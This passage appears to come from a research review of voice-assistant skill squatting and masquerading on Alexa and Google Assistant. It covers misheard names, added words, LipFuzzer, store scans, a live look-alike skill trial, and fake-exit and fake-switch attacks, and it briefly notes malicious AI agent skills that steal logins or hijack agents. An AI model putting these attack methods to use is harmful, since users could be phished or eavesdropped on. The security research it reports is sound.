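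In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues compare the rule to the way internet routers forward data. A router also looks for the longest match and sends each packet towards the most specific matching address in its table. This is safe on the internet because every machine has its own address and every packet carries its destination in a fixed place. Alexa, however, lets several skills share a name, and users mix the name in with the rest of their request.

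To measure the effect, the team picked ten skills on each platform and registered longer versions of their names, adding words from its survey of speaker owners. A synthetic voice then spoke each original name with the added word.

| What the user adds | Squatter's spelling | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" after the name | please | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "the" before the name | the | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
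| "my" before the name | my | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "app" after the name | app | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "please" after the name | plese | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| "my" before the name | mai | not tested | 10 of 10 |

Google's zeros make it look safer than it was. Zhang, Mi and colleagues attribute them to a filter on suspicious words in skill names, which evidently did not cover "app". The filter checked how a name was spelled, but users only speak it. When the team registered the same names with "plese" and "mai", a spoken "please" or "my" opened the squatter every time. They suggest that an attacker could make the name less conspicuous by using an ordinary word that sounds similar, as in "Capital One Police".

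The team said it tested only ten skills because uploading each name takes time. The results were still far more uniform than those for misheard names, and the attack does not depend on the user's accent. It works only on people who add the right word, such as "please", which many Echo owners say.

### When the speaker gets the name wrong

A user can also say the wrong name. In 2019 a different team at Texas A&M University, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, studied such slips in *Life after Speech Recognition* with a tool they named LipFuzzer. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many slightly altered inputs, in this case spoken commands, and seeing which ones it handles badly.

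The team first checked whether slips cause trouble in practice. They asked 40 crowd workers to use 30 popular Alexa skills, collected 521 recordings and kept the 312 that were complete and clear enough. When they played these to an Echo, 193 did what the worker intended and 119 did not. To rule out speech recognition errors, they had two people transcribe each failed recording, kept the 109 transcripts on which both agreed, and played clean synthetic speech of these to Alexa. It still failed on 84, or 77%. The team attributed the other 25 failures to recognition errors, mostly caused by accents.

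Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the intent classifier is mainly to blame. That is harsh, because some workers said the wrong name. One asked for "Airport Security Wait for Line" instead of "Airport Security Line Wait Times", and another said "Thirty Two Money Trip with Nick Truth" instead of "Thirty Two Money Tip with Nick True". A classifier that fails to find a skill by a name nobody has registered is arguably working properly. The workers also had to repeat unfamiliar names from memory after seeing or hearing them, which makes mistakes more likely than when people open a skill they use every day.

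LipFuzzer is designed to predict such slips for any skill. The team gathered 498 observations about how people misspeak from linguistics papers and English-teaching websites. Of these, 53 concern sounds, 264 concern words and 181 concern grammar. For example, speakers blend "person" and "people" into "perple", swap endings so that "he packed two trunks" becomes "he packs two trunked", or say "turn on my yard camera" when the command is "show my yard camera". Some differences are regional, such as "hotdish" for "entree" in Minnesota. The team turned each observation into a rule that a program could apply to a sentence.

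Applying every rule everywhere would produce far too many variants. Even the phrase "open the truck" has 12 letters, each of which could change into 25 others, before any change to sounds or whole words. LipFuzzer therefore ranks the possible changes with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked possibilities with a probability on each link. One node might stand for "the word ends in -ed" and another for "the word ends in -s". The link from node *i* to node *j* carries an estimate of how often people say the second form when they mean the first:

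$$p_{ij} = \frac{\text{times speakers changed } i \text{ into } j}{\text{times } i \text{ was the correct form}}$$

The team estimated these probabilities by having crowd workers repeat sentences containing the forms, and updated the estimates with the slips from the earlier experiment. Sound, vocabulary and grammar each have a separate network.

To test a skill, LipFuzzer takes an example command from its store page, breaks it into phonemes, words and grammatical forms, looks each up in the networks and generates altered commands. It drops any change whose probability is below a cutoff of 0.483. A synthetic voice then speaks the altered commands to a real device. A change counts as effective if the assistant doesn't do what the correct command would have done.

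On 1,104 commands from popular skills, the cutoff removed about half the variants and raised the share of effective ones from 42.5% to 59.5%. LipFuzzer ended up with nearly ten slips per command. The team also asked sixty people with some technical background to think of ways users might misspeak, and they came up with about two per command.

### What LipFuzzer's store-wide counts mean

The team then ran LipFuzzer on 98,261 example commands from 32,892 Alexa skills and 9,044 commands from 2,328 Google actions.

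| | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 32,892 | 2,328 |
| Flagged as potentially vulnerable | 26,790 (81%) | 2,295 (99%) |
| Flagged skills tested on a real device | 1,000 | 200 |
| Confirmed | 715 (71.5%) | 59 (29.5%) |

LipFuzzer flags a skill if it can generate at least one plausible slip for the skill's commands, so the second row mostly shows that people can garble almost any English phrase. The last row is more useful. If the samples are representative, about 19,000 Alexa skills (58% of those examined) and nearly 700 Google actions (29%) would pass the device test.

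In this test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted a skill as vulnerable if a slip in its name kept it from opening, for instance when Alexa replied that it couldn't find the skill. No malicious skill was registered under the wrong name, so the test measures how many skills leave a gap that an attacker could fill by registering the slip and hoping that enough people make it. The researchers call their percentages lower bounds because they did not count cases in which the device stayed silent. That is fair as a count of gaps, but the number of skills an attacker could profitably squat is surely much smaller. They also compare their totals with the 25 names from Kumar and colleagues' test and conclude that LipFuzzer finds far more, but for those 25, a rival skill did open in place of the target.

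The gap between Alexa and Google probably comes from how strictly each one matches names. Google Assistant always tolerated small deviations, such as "True Banks" for "True Bank". Alexa required a nearly exact name until the user had enabled the skill. For example, saying "Pay-ple" failed to enable the PayPal skill, but once it was enabled, all five garbled versions of "ask PayPal to check my balance" worked. Long names were harder to match, so people who ask for "Skyrim Special Edition" will not get the game "Skyrim Very Special Edition".

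The team ran one real attack, against a harmless skill they had published themselves, "The True Bank Skill". They uploaded four other skills under names that LipFuzzer had suggested, such as "The Truth Bank Skill". Thirty people saw the correct commands and recorded themselves saying them, and the team played the recordings to Alexa. According to the paper, three of the four impostors opened, but according to the slides by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, all four did. The team does not report how many of the 30 people's recordings opened an impostor, which is the figure needed to compare this attack with the others.

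### Recogniser, classifier or speaker

The teams disagree about which part of the system is to blame, largely because each designed its experiment so that errors would come mostly from one part. Kumar and colleagues used recordings of people reading words correctly, so a wrong result had to come from the assistant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues played clear synthetic speech with the wrong words in it, so the recogniser had little chance to fail. Neither design can show how often each kind of error happens in people's homes.

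| Attack | Where the error starts | Would perfect speech recognition stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: "call" for "coal" | Recogniser | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues: "cell" for "sell" | Nowhere, since the sounds are identical | No |
| Zhang, Mi and colleagues: "Florida state quiz" | Recogniser | Yes |
| Zhang, Mi and colleagues: "sleep sounds please" | Intent classifier | No |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues: "The Truth Bank Skill" | Speaker | No |

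If a user says "Truth Bank" when they mean "True Bank", better recognition might make things worse. An accurate recogniser will transcribe the slip exactly and send the user to the impostor skill, while a less accurate one might write "True Bank".

The tests also suggest that the intent classifier corrects a fair number of errors. Zhang, Mi and colleagues took 17 Alexa skill names that the recogniser got wrong every time and registered a rival skill under each exact wrong transcript. For 5 to 7 of the names, the rival never opened. "Boil" looks like a similar case. Outside testers can't tell whether the classifier corrected the transcript or the recogniser produced a different one once the new names existed.

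### What a test account leaves out

Kumar and colleagues say their main assumption is that skills in a developer account open the same way as skills in the store. In their test each target had one rival, but the store has tens of thousands of other names, ratings that seem to influence Alexa's choice, and users who have already enabled some of the skills.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues also published four look-alike skills in the live Alexa store, where real customers opened them. *SkillFence* (2022), which is mainly about a defence, ran a more controlled test on 53 published Alexa skills with unusually similar-sounding names, requesting each one with none of them enabled. A synthetic voice made the requests in 106 trials, each pairing a skill with a close neighbour. The wrong skill opened in 30 trials (28%), and no skill opened in 14. With human speech spliced together from audiobook recordings,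 the wrong skill opened in 13 of 48 trials (27%). These skills came from ordinary developers, so this kind of confusion happens without an attacker. A typical skill would be confused less often, though, because the 53 were chosen for their similar names.

When the team enabled the target skill first, the wrong skill did not open in any of the 154 trials. This limits the threat considerably, because a bank's customers have to enable its skill to link their accounts, so a sound-alike name would mostly catch people who have not yet set the skill up. The trials did not separately examine whether enabling a skill also protects it from a longer matching name such as "capital one please".

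Lentzsch and colleagues compared 36 pairs of published skills whose names differ only in spelling, punctuation or spacing, or sound the same. In 28 pairs, Alexa consistently opened the same skill on both test accounts, and in the other eight it found no matching skill. It usually opened the skill with the standard spelling, such as "snake facts" over "snek facts", "flick finder" over "flic finder", and "recipe organizer" over the British "recipe organiser". It also chose names without punctuation, such as "farmers market" over "farmer's market". An attacker therefore seems unlikely to divert users from a skill with an ordinary name by inventing a new spelling. But a company whose brand has an odd spelling could be vulnerable, since an attacker could register the ordinary one.

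Tests run from a developer account also skip store review, but review is not hard to pass. Zhang, Mi and colleagues submitted five skills with confusable names to Amazon and one to Google, including "smart gap" (for "smart cap") and "walk log" (for "work log"), and all six passed. The *SkillFence* team submitted a skill with the invocation name "phit bit". Amazon's reviewers stopped them from copying the graphics of Fitbit, the fitness-tracker maker, but let them list Fitbit's own login and privacy-policy addresses. In one round, a reviewer complained that the skill did not work, because asking for it opened the real Fitbit skill. In a later round, the request opened the imitation and Amazon approved it, though the team never published it.

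In these experiments, software or volunteers reading from a list spoke the requests to test accounts, and no one needed anything from the skills. The experiments therefore can't show whether a real user would notice that the wrong skill had opened or would answer its questions. Zhang, Mi and colleagues describe what an impostor could try, such as sending a card with a false customer-service number to the Alexa app on the user's phone, where it stays in the activity history.

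### Other languages and later years

Nearly all of this evidence is in American English. *Semantic-Fuzzing-Based Empirical Analysis of Voice Assistant Systems of Asian Symbol Languages* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts LipFuzzer's approach to Chinese. Mao and colleagues argue that rules for English slips do not carry over, because the two languages build meaning differently, so they drew new rules from speech errors, hesitations and near-synonyms in a collection of Chinese text. Like LipFuzzer, their tool, Harmony-Fuzzer, uses Bayesian networks to keep the number of variants manageable. They then designed malicious skills to test the results and concluded that squatting on Chinese assistants is feasible if the attacker chooses the right slips. This supports the general idea in a second language, but it doesn't show that Chinese assistants are as easy to attack as Alexa was.

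Since 2022, the subject has appeared mostly in surveys. *Sok* (2024), a review of security in voice-controlled systems, still explains the attacks with the examples "Capital Won" and "Capital One Please". It adds a related type that does not require a skill, in which the attacker aims to make a legitimate service misinterpret a request.

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2018 and 2019 attacks on current assistants. The success rates for misheard names are probably out of date, because recognisers have improved so much. The "please" attack depends on a matching rule that better recognition doesn't affect, but Amazon or Google could change that rule at any time without announcing it.

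## Scans of skill stores for confusable names

In late 2017, two of the teams that ran the test attacks also checked whether the stores already contained names suited to squatting. A skill's code runs on its developer's server, so the teams could not inspect it. Instead, they collected the public listings and compared names.

### How the name scanner works

On 11 November 2017, Zhang, Mi and colleagues collected the listings of 19,670 Alexa skills by outside developers, and two weeks later they collected those of 1,001 Google actions. Google listed its actions only inside a phone app, so the team used a program to press the share button on each one and get the address of its web page.

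Their scanner looks for rival names, meaning names of skills that might open when someone requests the original. It first makes variations of each name by adding words. The team tried automatic paraphrasing tools, but none could guarantee phrases that an assistant would still recognise as a command to open a skill. They instead took from their survey of speaker owners 11 phrases that people put before a skill's name, such as "my", and 6 that people put after it, such as "please". For a skill named "chase bank", the scanner looks for "my chase bank" and "chase bank please", as well as for names that sound like "chase bank".

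Next, the scanner converts the names to phonemes. The CMU dictionary, which gives pronunciations for 134,000 English words, lacked 1,564 of the 9,120 different words in the names, so the team trained a neural network to predict the missing pronunciations from spelling.

Finally, the scanner measures the edit distance between names, weighted so that a swap between similar sounds costs less. Zhang and colleagues judged similarity from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in the dictionary, like the two ways of saying "either". If some speakers often use one phoneme where others use another, the two are probably easy to confuse. The team lined up each pair of pronunciations with as few changes as possible and set the cost of replacing phoneme *a* with phoneme *b* at

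$$\text{cost}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{SF(a,b) + SF(b,a)}{F(a) + F(b)}$$

F(*a*) is how often *a* appears in the lined-up pairs, and SF(*a*, *b*) is how often *b* replaces *a*. When a phoneme is added or missing, either *a* or *b* is "none".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AH appears 900 times and AA 300 times, AA replaces AH 70 times, and AH replaces AA 50 times. The cost is 1 − (70 + 50) / (900 + 300) = 0.9, which is also the distance between "luck" (L AH K) and "lock" (L AA K). If another pair of vowels appeared 1,400 times in total and replaced each other 350 times, the cost would be 0.75. Two phonemes that never replace each other have a cost of 1, the maximum.

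The team then chose how close two names must be to count as competing. In their experiment, the distance between a misheard name and its incorrect transcript was 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human ones. To be cautious, they used stricter limits of 0 (names that sound identical) and 1.

The upper limit can include names that Alexa never confuses and probably misses some that it does. A single phoneme change adds at most 1 to the distance, so every pair of names one phoneme apart falls within the limit, however different the two sounds are. "Cat quiz" and "bat quiz" would count as rivals even if Alexa never confused them. "Florida snake quiz" and "Florida state quiz" differ in two phonemes and probably fall outside the limit, although a skill with the second name received requests meant for the first when the team tested it.

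### Rival names in the Alexa store

| Alexa skills, out of 19,670 | Distance 0 | Distance 1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| With any rival name | 3,718 (19%) | 4,718 (24%) |
| With a rival spelled differently | 531 (2.7%) | 2,630 (13%) |
| With a rival formed by adding words | 345 (1.8%) | 938 (4.8%) |

In the first row, 3,187 of the 3,718 skills at distance 0 had only rivals with exactly the same name. Amazon allows identical names, and anyone can find them without a scanner. The paper's text gives 3,655 instead of 3,718, a difference too small to affect the argument.

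That leaves 531 skills whose names sound the same as another skill's but are spelled differently. "Cat fax" had the most matches, because 66 skills were named "cat facts" and many people drop the T in "facts". If the scanner counted the "cat facts" skills as well as "cat fax", these 67 skills make up about one in eight of the 531.

The count rises fivefold, to 2,630, when the limit moves from 0 to 1. Plurals probably explain much of this, since "cat fact" and "cat facts" are one phoneme apart.

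The team found only four skills on Google's store with a sound-alike at distance 1 or less. Google refused identical names, but its store also had far fewer skills. A store with a twentieth as many names has about a four-hundredth as many pairs that could be confused, so the count would have been low under almost any rules.

### Names that Alexa was known to mishear

Kumar and colleagues first searched a December 2017 list of 25,150 Alexa skill names for 24 words that Alexa systematically misheard, though a skill's listed name can differ from the name users speak. Eleven of the words appeared in the names of 31 skills. An attacker could therefore register "Quick Com" to capture requests for "Quick Calm", or "Comic Khan Dates" to capture requests for "Comic Con Dates".

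They then applied their list of phoneme errors, which covers words outside the original 188, and found 381 pairs of existing skills whose names Alexa might confuse. The word "fact" contributed more pairs than any other, because Alexa often transcribes it as "facts" or "fax".

Using the same list, Kumar and colleagues estimated that an attacker could in theory squat 16,836 of 23,238 skill names, or 72.5%. This figure describes names that someone could register, whereas the 381 pairs were already in the store. They acknowledge that they did not test it, because they had no recordings of the names. When they tried the method on new words, Alexa made a predicted error at least once for only 28% of them. If skill names behaved like those words, the share of names open to squatting would fall to about a fifth, and some of those errors would be too rare to be useful to an attacker.

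### Five English-speaking stores in 2020

In the largest scan, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) collected 199,295 listings from Amazon's stores in 11 countries in July 2020. Their paper, *SkillVet*, presents a machine-learning system that checks whether a skill's privacy policy accounts for the personal data the skill requests, but it also compares skill names in the five English-speaking stores.

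The researchers divided the plain phoneme distance between two names by the length of the longer one. "Panda Facts" has ten phonemes and "Panda Fact" has nine, so the one-phoneme difference gives a distance of 0.1. They left out names containing words missing from the CMU dictionary.

| Store | Names compared | Nearest name within 0.1 | Nearest name within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43,410 | 8.8% | 27.5% |
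| United Kingdom | 21,950 | 7.8% | 24.2% |
| India | 21,389 | 14.3% | 31.3% |
| Canada | 19,209 | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| Australia | 17,974 | 6.9% | 24.7% |

These figures evidently exclude identical spellings, because the US share within 0.1 is 3,830 names, while Lentzsch and colleagues had found six months earlier that 9,948 US skills shared a name with another skill. Two entries are doubtful, since the paper's text gives 5% and 15% for the United States, and the Australian count of 673 names would be 3.7%.

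Most of the closest pairs were singular and plural forms of the same name. Others differed more in spelling than in sound, such as "Sweet Facts" and "Wheat Facts", which differ by three letters but only one phoneme.

Because the measure divides by length, one changed phoneme counts for more in a short name. "Luck" and "lock" differ in one of three phonemes, a distance of 0.33, so neither limit catches them, although "Lock" received 82% of the requests for "Luck" in the test by Kumar and colleagues. "Test Your Luck" and "Test Your Lock" are only 0.1 apart and would count as confusable, but nobody has shown that Alexa is more likely to confuse the longer pair.

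Lentzsch and colleagues set a much stricter limit in their January 2020 scan. They encoded US invocation names with three standard phonetic codes, which give words that sound alike the same or nearly the same code, and found 338 pairs with an average similarity of at least 0.96. They then checked these by hand and dropped those that sound clearly different when spoken, such as "github stats" and "github status". Of the 85 pairs they kept, 32 were homophones or near-homophones, 29 differed in spelling, 18 in punctuation and 6 in spacing.

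| Scan | Date | Confusable means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | November 2017 | Weighted distance of 1 or less | 2,630 skills |
| Kumar and colleagues | December 2017 | Predicted from Alexa's phoneme errors | 381 pairs |
| Lentzsch and colleagues | January 2020 | Similarity of 0.96, then a check by hand | 85 pairs |
| Edu and colleagues, US store | July 2020 | Distance of 0.1 or less, divided by length | 3,830 names |

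The counts depend mostly on how each study defined a confusable name. The count of 85 pairs came from a store about three times the size of the one behind the count of 2,630 skills. Only Lentzsch and colleagues played some of their pairs to Alexa. For 28 of the 36 pairs they tried, Alexa opened the same skill whichever name was spoken. The other three counts, like LipFuzzer's much larger total, may include many names that Alexa does not mix up.

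### The suspicious cases

The strongest candidate for deliberate squatting is a skill with the invocation name "me a dog fact". A popular skill was named "dog fact", and someone who wants it might well say "Alexa, tell me a dog fact". "Tell" is one of the words that introduce a skill's name, so the rest of the request matches the longer name exactly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the name makes no sense unless the developer meant to intercept requests for "dog fact".

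Zhang and colleagues are probably right that the developer wanted that sentence. But a developer who only wanted people to open a dog-fact skill with a natural phrase would choose the same name, and the effect on "dog fact" is the same whether or not the developer is an attacker. Zhang and colleagues do not report what the skill did once it was open.

Zhang and colleagues also found two skills, "SCUBA Diving Trivia" and "Soccer Geek", that both used the invocation name "space geek". Another 18 skills with that invocation name gave facts about the universe. Zhang and colleagues thought the two skills were deliberately using a popular name. It is at least as likely that the developers copied a sample skill and never changed its name.

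Kumar and colleagues examined their 381 pairs individually and picked out eight that deserved a closer look. "Cat Fax" was one, because it appeared to do the same thing as "Cat Facts" but came from a different developer. The name would be an odd choice for an attack, because Amazon lets anyone register "Cat Facts" itself, and when Lentzsch and colleagues tested similar pairs, Alexa tended to open the skill with the standard spelling. Some of the other names look like jokes or slang, such as "Magic Hate Ball" (for "Magic Eight Ball") and "Snek Helper" (for "Snake Helper").

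"Phish Geek" is the only case with some evidence that a real user reached the wrong skill. The skill offers facts about the American rock band Phish, while "Fish Geek" offers facts about fish. A reviewer of "Phish Geek" complained of hearing no facts about the band, only things like "Some fish have fangs!" The two names sound identical, so the recogniser had to choose a spelling, and it seems to have chosen the ordinary word. Nothing suggests that the developer of "Fish Geek" was trying to attract fans of the band.

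### Why a collision does not prove intent

Some names are bound to collide by chance, because the 17,268 different invocation names in the 2017 Alexa store form about 149 million pairs and many developers draw on the same few words. Edu and colleagues found the word "fact" 3,905 times in names across the stores, used by 1,979 developers. "Cat Facts" appeared 171 times in the English-speaking stores. At least 7% of all skills came from drag-and-drop platforms that supply free samples to customise, and these platforms produced over 40% of the fact skills that end after a single exchange.

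Skills with nothing worth stealing also often share names. Su, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *"Are You Home Alone?" "Yes"*, counted 1,260 invocation names that more than one Alexa skill used in August 2019. One of them, "whose turn", belonged to 35 skills that help a household decide who takes out the rubbish.

Some developers deliberately duplicate their own skills. Edu and colleagues found 968 skills that shared both their name and their developer's name with another skill in the same store. One developer had six skills named "Africa Facts" in the British store. Edu and colleagues suspect that such developers want to raise the odds that Alexa picks one of their skills. Lentzsch and colleagues found one developer who had registered both "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", two spellings of a Sikh greeting, probably for the same reason. Other developers could lose some users this way, but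 that is much less harmful than the theft of a bank customer's details.

In a few pairs, different developers offered the same service under names that sound alike. "I. p. lookup" and "eye pee lookup" both report where an internet address is located. The listings don't show whether one developer copied the other or both picked the obvious name and spelled out the letters differently.

A skill's behavior after it opens would be better evidence, for instance whether it imitates the target's greeting or asks for details that only the target needs. Scans of listings cannot show this, and opening the skill once is not enough either, because its behavior can change later. Su and colleagues published a skill that asked "Do you want to hear a joke?" and, after Amazon had approved it, changed the question to "Are you home alone?"

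Poor handling of personal data is too common to single out squatters. Edu and colleagues found that, in the English-speaking stores, 43% of the 1,758 skills that requested personal data through Amazon's permission system did not fully account for that data in their privacy policies. A list of skills that both sound like another company's skill and ask for the same data would be more useful for finding squatters, but none of these teams compiled one.

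### No confirmed campaign

Kumar and colleagues had "no clear evidence" that anyone had squatted any of their eight skills on purpose. Zhang and colleagues said only that attacks might already be happening. Lentzsch and colleagues looked for developers who systematically registered names to impersonate other skills, and found none.

Their negative result is the most useful of the three, but the limit of 0.96 leaves out almost all added-word squatting, because "sleep sounds please" is much longer than "sleep sounds". The scan was also done two years after the researchers had warned Amazon, and Lentzsch and colleagues note that Amazon's countermeasures may be why they found nothing. The scan would miss squatters whom Amazon had already removed. It would also miss squatters who used an identical name, because it listed only near matches.

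No later report appears to have confirmed a case. In 2024, *Sok* still described both kinds of squatting as things attackers may do, and cited the academic studies as evidence.

Attackers have, however, copied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend text-based AI agents and that people share through public registries. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned such skills and later added code that steals login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that checked the behaviour of 98,380 agent skills and confirmed two types of attacker, those who steal data and those who hijack the agent.

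Researchers could confirm those attacks because they can download an agent skill, read its scripts and run it in isolation. All they can do with a voice skill is talk to it. Requests and replies pass through Amazon's cloud, so only Amazon can compare what a user asked for with what the skill replied.

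## Look-alike skills in front of real users

Zhang, Mi and colleagues published look-alike skills in the Alexa store and logged what people said to the skills, to find out what happens when customers open the wrong one. Other researchers have tested whether people can tell an outside developer's skill from Alexa itself.

### Four versions of "sleep sounds"

Zhang, Mi and colleagues targeted "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds", which had more reviews than any other Alexa skill in November 2017. Users open it by saying "sleep sounds". The team published four skills with the invocation names "sleep sounds please", "soothing sleep sounds", "the sleep sounds" and "sleep sounds", the last identical to the target's. They also published a control skill named "incredible fast sleep". People were unlikely to say that name while asking for something else, so the team assumed that everyone who opened the control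 had meant to.

All five skills played sleep sounds, and none asked for personal details. The team deliberately gave the look-alikes different welcome messages from the target's and offered 9 sounds where the target had 63, so a misdirected user had two chances to notice the mistake. A real attacker would copy the welcome message, so people might stay longer with a real imitation than with these skills.

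The paper gives two sets of totals. The introduction reports 2,699 users and 21,308 spoken commands in a month, while the results cover three weeks, in which the four look-alikes had 872 users. At that rate they would have had only about 1,250 users in a month, and the team does not explain the gap. The figures below come from the three-week data because only those data separate the look-alikes from the control.

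| Invocation name | Users | Requests per user | Requests the skill could not handle, per user | Immediate exits per user | Exits without playing a sound, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 9.58 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 10.44 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 8.49 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 10.18 | 1.59 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
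| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 6.12 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

People who opened "sleep sounds please" left immediately ten times as often as those who opened the control, and left without playing anything almost seven times as often. They also made twice as many requests the skill could not handle. More than 20% of the requests the look-alikes could not handle were for sounds only the target offered. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues suggest that users left quickly because they noticed the wrong skill had opened.

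### Why the trial cannot count the misdirected users

The early exits are the best evidence that Alexa sent some people to the wrong skill. All four look-alikes had early-exit rates at least five times the control's, and so many people are unlikely to have opened a sleep-sound skill and left at once unless they expected something else.

The user counts are less convincing. "Sleep sounds please" had more users than the control, which the team says in the slides suggests it had "actually stolen users" from the target. But "the sleep sounds" and "sleep sounds" had fewer users than the control. "Sleep sounds", an exact copy of the target's name, had the fewest, perhaps because Alexa usually opened the popular original when it heard that name.

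The requests that the skills could not handle are weaker evidence than they look, because users of "sleep sounds please" made more requests of every kind. That skill could not handle 11.6% of its requests, compared with 9.2% for the control. The requests for the target's own sounds are stronger evidence, but the team does not say how many control users also asked for them. Someone who has never heard of the target might well ask a sleep-sound skill for a noise that happens to be on the target's longer list.

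These figures don't show how many users were misdirected. The 0.61 immediate exits per user do not mean that 61% of users left at once, since one person may have opened and left the skill five times. "Sleep sounds please" had about 180 more immediate exits than it would have had at the control's rate, and these could have come from 180 people or from a few dozen.

That count leaves out people who never noticed the mistake. They would have picked a sound and gone to sleep, and they look the same in the logs as satisfied customers. They are the most valuable victims for an attacker because they would be the most likely to answer a question.

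Some of the people who left may not have wanted the target either. "Sleep sounds" is an ordinary description as well as a name, and someone who says "play sleep sounds please" may have no particular skill in mind. They could leave because the skill asked which sound they wanted instead of playing one. The team could not ask users what they had wanted, because Amazon hides users' identities from developers. Each user also has a different code in each skill, so someone who tried two look-alikes counts twice among the 872.

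### What owners said about their habits

Zhang, Mi and colleagues also surveyed 105 Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each received a dollar. To check that respondents used skills, the team asked them to describe several and dropped anyone whose answers made no sense. The average respondent was 37 and used 5.8 skills a week.

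| | Echo owners | Google Home owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked "open Sleep Sounds please" as something they had said | 64% | 55% |
| Used "please" in at least one example of their own | 50% | 41% |
| Had opened a skill they did not intend to open | 29% | 27% |
| Had tried to open a second skill while using one | 26% | 24% |
| Had tried to change the volume by voice while using a skill | 48% | 51% |
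| Had tried to close a skill and failed | 30% | 29% |
| Usually knew a skill had ended because it said goodbye | 23% | 37% |
| Usually knew because the assistant stopped talking | 52% | 45% |
| Usually knew because the light went off | 25% | 18% |

The multiple-choice question about whether people had added words to make a request sound more natural made it easier to answer yes, because it offered seven examples of doing so and only one way to say no. In respondents' own written examples, "please" was 14 points less common than in the multiple-choice answers, in both groups.

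Even the lower figures may be too high. In the published questionnaire, the request for examples comes after the list that includes "open Sleep Sounds please", so respondents had just read the word. The Echo owners who answered gave nearly five examples each, and were counted if even one contained "please". The survey therefore supports the claim that many owners sometimes say "please", but not that half of all requests contain it.

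Of all respondents, 28% reported having opened an unintended skill. This figure leaves out anyone who did so without noticing. It also doesn't show how often this happens, because respondents were asked only whether it had ever happened.

The last three rows matter most for security. About 78% of respondents relied on a goodbye or silence to tell that a skill had ended, but a skill can say goodbye or go silent while it is still running.

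### Skills that imitate other skills or pretend to close

In squatting, the attacker relies on the wrong skill opening. Zhang, Mi and colleagues also described masquerading, in which a skill that is already running imitates the assistant or another skill. The user may have opened the imitating skill deliberately.

In one version of the attack, a malicious skill pretends to switch to another skill. Suppose someone using a trivia skill says "open PayPal". Alexa ran one skill at a time and passed almost everything the user said to that skill until it closed, so the trivia skill receives the request. It can then reply that it is PayPal and ask for a login. The real PayPal skill never runs, and the user hears nothing unusual because Alexa reads every skill's replies in the same voice.

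The other version is a fake exit. When a user said "stop" or "cancel", Alexa usually relied on the skill to close itself. Only "exit" made Alexa force the skill to close. In the survey, 91% of Echo owners said they used "stop" and 14% said "exit". A malicious skill can answer "stop" with "Goodbye" and stay open, because each reply from the developer's server includes a setting that controls whether the conversation ends.

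The assistant's time limit restricts how long a skill can stay open after a false goodbye. If the user says nothing, Alexa waits six seconds, plays a follow-up message from the skill, waits another six seconds and then closes the skill. The follow-up is meant for prompts such as "Are you still there?", but it can be a silent audio file. Alexa allowed files of up to 90 seconds, so a skill could stay open for 6 + 90 + 6 = 102 seconds after its false goodbye. If it also attached a silent file to the goodbye itself, it could stay open for 192 seconds. Google Assistant allowed longer files and played the follow-up twice, so the equivalent times were 264 and 384 seconds.

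These limits apply if nobody speaks. If the device picks up any speech, the skill receives it as text and can answer with more silence, which restarts the time limit. In a room where people are talking, the skill could keep running indefinitely.

An Echo's light stays on while the device is listening, so a user who looked at it could catch a fake exit. But most people in the survey did not rely on the light, and some users might be across the room or in bed. Google Assistant announces each skill aloud, which was stronger protection, but the team found a simpler way around it than playing a recording. They could type any sentence into the skill name field in Google's testing tool, and the assistant would say it in its own accent.

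### Switching and stopping in the trial logs

The sleep-sound skills did not try any of this on the public, but the logs show how often they could have. Of the 9,582 requests that the team analysed, 52 were attempts to open another skill, and 485 were attempts to stop or cancel the current one. (The requests in the table above add up to 9,993, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The 52 attempts are about one in 184 requests, while a quarter of the survey's respondents said they had tried to switch skills. The two figures are compatible because the survey covered everything that owners remembered doing, and the trial covered three weeks with skills that people used at bedtime. Some users were so sure that switching would work that they swore at Alexa when it did not.

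The count of 52 also excludes people who thought they were talking to Alexa itself. When the sleep-sound skills asked which sound they wanted, some users asked for the weather in Northridge or told the skill to switch off the television. One said "I'm home". The team later used a program to search the logs for all these kinds of requests and confirmed 326. An attacker could use these too, for instance by replying that Alexa needs a password before it can control the television.

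The 485 requests to stop are normal behaviour, since nearly everyone closes a skill sooner or later. An attacker who fakes an exit therefore does not have to wait for the user to make a mistake, which makes the fake exit a more dependable attack than the fake switch. It may yield less, though, because people who think a device has stopped listening will not tell it their card number, and the attacker only overhears what they say to one another.

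The team counted opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Nobody in the trial heard a false goodbye or a fake PayPal skill, so the team could not tell from the logs how many people would have believed one. Testing that would mean deceiving people in their homes, possibly while they discussed private matters, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow it. Researchers have instead used surveys with recorded conversations.

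### Telling a skill from Alexa

In spring 2019, Major and colleagues surveyed 237 people, of whom 103 were students at an American university and 134 were Mechanical Turk workers with a degree. About half owned an Alexa device. The team first asked people what they believed about Alexa, then told them that outside developers make many of its skills, and finally played recordings and asked who or what was speaking.

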